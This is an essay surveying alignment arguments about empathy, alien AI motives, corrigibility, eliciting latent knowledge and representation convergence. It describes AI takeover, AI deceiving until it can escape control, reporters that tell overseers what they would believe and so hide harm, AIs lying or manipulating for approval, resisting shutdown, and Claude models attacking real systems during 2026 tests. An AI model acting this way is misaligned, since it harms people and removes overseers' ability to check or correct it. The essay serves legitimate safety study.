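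Being vulnerable to harm seems insufficient to make a machine care about people. People with psychopathy can be injured, impoverished and killed like anyone else, yet they tend to care little about others. Something has to connect the machine's welfare with other people's, and it is not obvious what would.

### Whether empathy comes free

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, proposes that empathy arises by itself when a brain learns to predict rewards. A brain has only a few built-in rewards, such as the taste of food, but can find itself in an enormous number of situations. It can't try them all, so it has to learn to predict how rewarding a new situation will be from its similarity to familiar ones.

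The brain also has reason to use the same concepts for itself and for others, because entirely separate concepts for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" would take about twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. If the two share most of their representation, the brain will apply what it has learned about the badness of its own pain to hers as well. On this view, empathy starts as a kind of error, which evolution then strengthened in some circumstances and suppressed in others.

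Millidge points out that this would explain why people empathize more with those who resemble them, and why empathy seems common among mammals. Rats, for example, will forgo food if getting it shocks another rat. If he is right, an AI that learned its rewards in a similar way might come to care about people somewhat without anyone designing it to.

Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that brains are good at attaching different feelings to similar things when the consequences differ. Tofu and feta look alike, both are food, and you can pick up either with a fork, but liking tofu won't make you keep liking feta once you've tasted it. The consequences of eating tofu yourself and watching a friend eat it also differ a great deal, because only eating it yourself fills you up.

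A comment under Millidge's essay makes the same objection using chocolate, and simple arithmetic shows how the correction would work. Suppose a child's brain predicts pleasure by adding up points. She has only known chocolate by eating it, so "someone is eating chocolate" and "I am the one eating" have always occurred together, and each gets 5 points for a pleasure of 10. When she sees her brother eating chocolate, she predicts a pleasure of 5, which is Millidge's spillover. But she doesn't feel that pleasure, and after enough of these errors, "someone is eating chocolate" gets 0 points and "I am the one eating" gets 10, so her predictions are right in both cases. She still uses the same concept of chocolate for herself and her brother, but she no longer shares his pleasure.

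Byrnes accepts that there may be some spillover in early childhood and that the overlap in concepts lasts, but he denies that this overlap is enough to make anyone care. He thinks human kindness must depend on some further mechanism that evolved for the purpose, perhaps one that prevents the correction.

Some spillover does seem to survive, which is a difficulty for Byrnes. Many adults cringe when they see someone punched in the stomach, although they have seen it in films dozens of times without feeling the blow. Byrnes answers that a needless flinch does almost no harm, while failing to flinch at a real punch can be disastrous, so a brain should be slow to unlearn the flinch. That is plausible, and it suggests that spillover might last in responses that do little harm when mistaken, which would not include a rat giving up food to spare another rat.

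Millidge largely concedes the point about learning. In the discussion under his essay, he agrees that strong optimization would probably remove the effect, and presents it as a starting point that deliberate training could strengthen. He establishes that a selfish learner with shared concepts could briefly value other people's welfare. Byrnes gives good reasons to expect that this won't last if the learner gets clear feedback and gains by telling the cases apart. Neither has tested this in an AI, and the tofu comparison doesn't prove that human empathy needs a special mechanism. Wyrick's networks are weak evidence for Byrnes's view, since their mirror-like activity peaked early in training and declined as they got better at the game.

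The dispute is only about concern for other people, not the ability to understand them. Millidge expects any sufficiently powerful learner to work out what other people think and feel, because this improves its predictions. He says a purely calculating agent could do this perfectly while feeling nothing for them. Byrnes likewise thinks that simulating other people comes naturally and can serve any motive, including a torturer's.

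Their disagreement also matters for self-other overlap training, which deliberately builds in what Millidge hoped would appear by itself. In the experiment with the blue and red agents, the researchers kept applying the overlap loss while they rewarded deception. If Byrnes is right, an agent that kept learning from that reward after the loss was removed would gradually learn to tell the two situations apart again and go back to setting traps.

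## Whether an AI with an alien model of people could be safe

Training may never make AI systems much like people, in which case everyone who uses them will depend on an alien model of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, expected AI to have such a model in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He thought human brains are so complicated that nobody could work out a theory of them from scratch, and that people predict each other only because each has a similar brain to use as a model. He calls this empathy, and it is a strong version of simulation theory. An AI could instead run one program for itself and a different one for the person it is predicting, so it would never need to put its own mind into a state like that person's.

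Yudkowsky uses "sympathy" to mean something further, hurting when someone else hurts. He suggests that it evolved easily because mirroring already existed, which made it a short step from predicting a relative's feelings to sharing them. An AI that predicted people without mirroring them would lack this easy route to sympathy. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would learn how people react so that it could get more paperclips out of them, and it might display a smile if that helped.

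Most of the evidence suggests that a system can predict people well without resembling them. People who have never felt pain can usually tell what hurts, and language models infer many beliefs and feelings by a process that doesn't look human. If anything, Yudkowsky overrated how much people depend on their own brains to understand others. A separate claim is that predicting people well doesn't bring any concern for them. Psychopathy shows that this is true of some humans, so it would be surprising if it were false of machines. A machine with an alien model might still care about people, but its concern would have to come from something other than its ability to predict them.

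### From alien motives to disaster

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, describes someone who drops a rock on his toe. They suggest that an onlooker winces because the human ability to imagine being someone else is not fully separate from the onlooker's own feelings. An AI has no toes and feels no pain, so it has to learn from the outside that this hurts. Yudkowsky and Soares don't doubt that it can, and they think a mind can understand people without wincing, just as a robot arm can work without blood. But they expect such a mind to lack the kindness that grew out of wincing at other people's pain.

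They believe this would be fatal in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Their best-known critic on this point is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) and then joined Anthropic. In a talk that December, he set out their argument roughly as follows.

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange motives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
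2. The world such an AI would like best is one that people would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create the world it likes best.
4. So if people build one with current methods, it will create a worthless world.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise. Natural selection couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty from human writing before developers start to shape their behaviour, so developers can work with those concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection on another page of the supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data*. They argue that learning from people helps, but not nearly enough, just as monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but still won't produce that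 act.

The analogy assumes that the chance is tiny, which is what the two sides disagree about. Monkeys hit keys at random, whereas developers can reward good behaviour and look at the results. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another reply to the book, criticises it for relying on parables and offering no theory that evidence could contradict. That criticism seems fair for the monkey analogy.

Even so, Carlsmith thinks the first premise may well be true. He quotes written reasoning in which a model repeatedly used the phrase "they parted illusions" while deciding whether to cheat on a task. He therefore asks what follows if AI motives are alien.

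Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on what kind of AI people build. He accepts that if an AI is given a long-term goal and allowed to reshape the world to achieve it, even a small error in the goal could ruin everything. But developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects certain actions, such as resisting being switched off, whatever it might gain by them. Researchers call an AI that accepts this kind of correction "corrigible". Carlsmith also imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in a few odd cases. It would still refuse to tell nearly all the lies that an honest AI would refuse to tell, and we trust honest people even though they disagree with each other about odd cases.

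Suppose an AI's closest concept to harm covers injuries, losses and distress, but not betrayals that nobody discovers. If the AI uses this concept only to rule out actions, it will refuse to poison people or empty their savings accounts, but it will wrongly allow a few harmful acts, such as secretly reading someone's diary. If it instead tries to minimize total harm, as it understands harm, it has a reason to keep every betrayal secret, because undiscovered betrayals don't add to the total.

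Searching for plans makes even the first, more modest use riskier. Suppose the AI's test for harm wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. If a user proposes a single harmful plan, the AI will almost certainly refuse. But if the AI is trying to make as much money as possible and considers 10,000 harmful plans, about ten will pass, and the most profitable plan that passes may be one of them. An AI that won't lie might find a way to mislead people without lying. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real problem and points out that it would also arise for an AI with perfectly human concepts.

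He also questions the third premise, which assumes that taking over the world would have almost no downside for the AI. An AI with a mild wish for power might not act on it if the attempt could fail, or if it strongly disliked what it would have to do. This objection is strong for AIs somewhat more capable than people, but much weaker for one that could easily take over in many different ways.

Readers of *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also objected that good behaviour now may be weak evidence of an AI's motives, because an AI that wanted only reward would behave well for as long as it couldn't escape human control. Carlsmith agrees that developers would first have to rule out such deception by other means. His argument covers only AIs that aren't deceiving anyone, which is a large assumption.

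His concession about predictability matters most for recognizing harm. Image-recognition programs label most photographs of cats correctly, but altered images that wouldn't fool a person can fool them. If we knew that a program identified cats exactly as people do, we would know that it makes only human mistakes, whereas an alien program's mistakes could be anywhere. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AI to change the world so much that people will have to extend their concepts to situations nobody has met before, and will want AI's help in doing so. An AI whose concept of harm had matched ours only in familiar cases would not help much with that.

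Carlsmith took some comfort from how well AI systems had behaved outside their training. The incidents of 2026, in which Claude models attacked real organizations' systems during tests, weaken that reassurance. But they are weak evidence of alien motives, because the models were pursuing the task they had been set and explained away the signs of harm much as a person might. Carlsmith calls it extremely scary to rely on superintelligent AIs with alien motives, and hopes that less powerful AIs will help people find an alternative.

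### Giving an AI human social drives

One alternative is to copy whatever makes people kind. Steven Byrnes, who denies that empathy arises by default, has tried to work out which drives produce it in the brain. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that people have a "sympathy reward", a signal in the brain that is pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when a friend seems to be suffering. A simplified version of his account multiplies three quantities:

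$$\text{reward}=f\times i\times w$$

*f* is 1 if the other person seems to be a friend and −1 if she seems to be an enemy. *i* is how important she seems, and *w* is how well she seems to be doing, which is negative if she is suffering. If a close friend (*i* = 2) is suffering (*w* = −3), the reward is −6. For a stranger who barely matters to the observer (*i* = 0.5), it is only −1.5. For an enemy as important as the friend, it is +6, so her suffering feels good to the observer.

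Byrnes also has to explain why the brain doesn't unlearn the sympathy reward, as he thinks it would unlearn empathy that merely spilled over from one's own feelings. In his example, a built-in alarm can respond to a spider in view but not to one behind the sofa. If only visible spiders set off the alarm, people would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. He therefore proposes that the alarm learns to respond to the thought of a spider. In the same way, the thought of a friend suffering in another country keeps triggering the sympathy reward, however often it occurs.

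Each part of the formula can go wrong. An observer may pay no attention to someone, or see her as an enemy, unimportant, better off than she is, or not really a person. Byrnes argues that the drive encourages these mistakes. Helping a suffering friend relieves the discomfort of thinking about her suffering, but so does looking away or deciding that she is probably fine. He thinks people dehumanize others partly for this reason.

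An AI with such a drive would therefore have a motive to misjudge harm, especially when helping was difficult. An indifferent AI would not have that motive, though the Claude incidents suggest that wanting to finish a task can have a similar effect. Concern seems to give people a reason to notice that someone is hurt, which those with psychopathy may lack, but then also a reason to stop noticing.

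Sympathy can also go to the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or take the wrong form, since people often want others to have what they would like themselves. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes warns that a powerful AI with only a sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. The AI would be acting on hedonism, but according to a desire theory of well-being it would be harming nearly all of them.

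He would therefore add an "approval reward", which makes people want their friends to think well of them and, over time, makes them proud of being honest or kind. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them. But an AI that wanted approval might brainwash people into admiring it, or lie whenever it was certain not to get caught.

Byrnes argues both sides of this problem in a dialogue with himself. He notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet is hardly bothered when he annoys people by openly disagreeing. He seems to stay honest more out of pride than fear. He concludes that such pride could survive in an AI with enormous power over people, but only if its designers set it up correctly. His argument relies on his own introspection, and he says the ideas need much more scrutiny.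 They also concern a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, not today's language models.

To sympathize with people, such an AI would need concepts of human emotions. Byrnes considers giving it emotions of its own but leans towards having it watch a great deal of video until it can predict people's feelings. Programmers would then find the relevant concepts inside it and label them. He isn't sure this would be enough for every kind of pride he has in mind. Still, even a plan to copy human kindness may not require an AI to have feelings in order to recognize them.

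### Whether Claude's caring is like a person's

Anthropic has taken another route, training Claude to be a warm and caring character. A 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, argues that this caring won't last if AI becomes much more powerful. According to the post, human empathy comes from two things Claude lacks. People evolved among relatives, and their brains are alike, so they feel some of what they see others feel.

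The human cases make this argument look weak. People with psychopathy have the same evolutionary history as everyone else and broadly similar brains, yet they care little about others. People born unable to feel pain can be highly empathic about pain they can't re-create. According to one reply to the post, two random members of a hunter-gatherer band would have been related by only 1 or 2%, compared with 50% for siblings, so kinship doesn't explain much of the kindness between band members. Caring may therefore have other possible origins, though none of this is evidence that Claude cares.

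The paper's better argument is a thought experiment. A man is grieving over his sick parent, and an actor follows him for a week until nobody can tell their grief apart. Then a doctor offers to cure the parent for $100,000. The man pays at once, but the actor doesn't, because he was only hired to copy the man.

A commenter replied that an actor has interests of his own apart from the role, while a language model trained only to predict text has none, so nobody is pretending behind the characters it produces. This is a strong reply for a model at that stage, but developers then train it further on programming and other long tasks, which could give it aims that compete with the character's kindness. Claude's emotion representations do affect what it does, but we can't infer from this whether it would stay kind when kindness conflicted with its other aims.

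The post's example of taking a pet to the vet might help settle the matter. The visit frightens the animal, which never learns why its owner took it there. An AI that cared about people would sometimes help them in ways that looked unkind, while one that had only learned to seem caring would avoid this. Commenters suggested testing for such differences where little is at stake, such as in an elaborate video game. Others pointed out the main difficulty, which is that models often realize they are being tested.

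### Harm that observers cannot see

Testing an AI also requires someone who knows the right answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what to do when the AI knows more than the people checking it. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what the security cameras will show under each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To predict that footage, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere, and the problem is how to get it to report the tampering to the people judging the plan.

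A similar case shows how this could hide harm to a person. Suppose an AI manages a nursing home and chooses treatments by how good the results will look on video. Mrs Lind has a painful infection, and one drug would stop her from moving or grimacing without relieving the pain. The AI's model includes both the infection and the drug, so it correctly predicts that she will look peaceful. The managers add a component called a reporter, which uses the AI's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is she in pain?" They train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

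The reporter could learn to do this in either of two ways. A "direct translator" finds whatever in the AI's model corresponds to pain and reports it. A "human simulator" predicts what a manager would believe after watching the video.

| Mrs Lind's condition | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| In pain and crying out | "In pain" | "In pain" |
| Well and chatting | "Not in pain" | "Not in pain" |
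| In pain but unable to move | "In pain" | "Not in pain" |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, where both reporters are perfect, so the managers can't tell which one they have. Labelling mistakes would make this worse, because training would then favour the human simulator. If the video misled the managers into mislabelling 10 of 1,000 training cases, a human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and a direct translator only 990.

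An AI's skill at modeling people's minds is part of the problem, because it lets the AI act as a human simulator, which answers with what people would believe instead of what the AI knows. An AI that couldn't model the people overseeing it couldn't take this shortcut.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question that isn't philosophically difficult. The AI may represent the diamond by its exact coordinates, while people think of it as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", but translating between the two is easy. It is much harder to say which facts about nerves and drugs amount to pain, and harder still to say which amount to being worse off. There would be less to translate if the AI's concepts were human-like. That is probably the best argument for human-like concepts, but it concerns whether people can check an AI's judgements, not whether those judgements are right.

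The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes one idea that uses pairs of situations with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But an answer can depend on facts the footage doesn't show and still be false.

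Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to. In the nursing home, this would mean checking whether the AI predicts a peaceful face for the usual reasons. This check might catch the drug without anyone having to find the AI's concept of pain. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness signal in language models that can also reveal information missing from a model's answers, but they found it using requests that people could already recognize as harmful.

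### Whether different learners reach the same concepts

The prize announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, assumes that the AI's model and the human's reflect the same reality, so some translation between them exists. That translation would be easier to find if different kinds of learners tended to arrive at similar concepts, as Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis states that as AI models improve, their representations converge on a shared picture of the world, whether the models learn from images or text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share this picture too, better models should match brain activity more closely.

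Researchers can test the hypothesis with about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then use a language model to find the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption, and count how many belong to the same ten pictures. About 1% would match by chance. The overlap grows as the language models get better.

Scores on other measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items, including the distances between them, also rose with model size. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores can rise even when two models have nothing in common. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, which can raise the scores. They also have more layers, so researchers who report the best match between any two layers are more likely to find a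 good one by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and used the resulting scores as a baseline.

The comparison covered 204 pairs of models. One common measure of overall arrangement had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for the overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the pairs increasingly matched in which things they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed things.

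The correction may have removed too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that in one family of models the correction turned a clear upward trend (0.68) into a strong downward one (−0.85). They attribute this reversal to picking the best layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the upward trend remained. They consider it an open question whether models converge in their overall arrangement.

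Similarity between models can also come from how engineers build them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models scored 0.864 for similarity before training and 0.612 after it, so training made them less alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards.

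For recognizing harm, this is mildly encouraging. A model that agreed with people about which things are similar would put an unpaid taxi fare next to theft. But it might still misjudge how bad each one is, since severity is more like a distance. The tests also used pictures and captions, not harms. And language models all learn from human writing, so their agreement is little evidence about a learner that had never read any. Representing pain and anger would help such a learner predict what people do next, much more than representing a betrayal that nobody ever discovers.

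Shared concepts would not guarantee an honest reporter either. Even if the AI's concept of pain matched the managers' exactly, a reporter that predicts what the managers would say (a human simulator) would fit their labels at least as well as one that reports what the AI knows (a direct translator).

### What human-likeness would cost

An AI with human concepts and drives would also have human faults. Language models can already pick up racial bias from text, and an AI that reacted to others as people do might also take many victims less seriously than a few. On Byrnes's account, it would sympathize less with anyone it didn't consider a friend.

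A human-like AI would also be easier to manipulate. Byrnes notes that if you care how someone feels, they can influence you by displaying feelings, real or not. A user who pretended to be desperate might persuade a sympathetic AI to help him hurt somebody else. The risk that the AI would manipulate people depends less on whether it is human-like. The paperclip maker smiles at people because it can predict how they will react, and an alien model that predicted them equally well would be just as useful to it. However, an AI that appeared to have human feelings might win people's trust more easily.

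Carlsmith adds that people would find an AI's situation intolerable. Developers test it constantly, change its values and switch it off. Humans generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI with human-like reactions might resist too. Some measures that keep an alien AI safe could also be wrong to use on such an AI.

Modeling human minds closely could itself cause harm. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI might simulate human minds in such detail that the simulations were conscious. It might create huge numbers of them to study human psychology, then delete them once it had learned enough. He called this "mind crime".

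The AI could do this with good intentions. Suppose it wants to find the gentlest way to tell a patient that she is dying, so it runs 1,000 detailed simulations of her, each hearing the news in slightly different words. If the simulations can feel anything, it has frightened 1,000 people to spare one person some distress. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could feel anything. If one could, the danger would depend on how the AI predicts the patient's reaction. It could use general knowledge about how patients take bad news without creating anything like a patient, which a complete simulation would do. An alien model could therefore be safer in this respect, unless it is the separate copy of a human mind that Yudkowsky suggested an AI could run. Nobody knows how much detail a model of a person can contain before it becomes someone who can be harmed.
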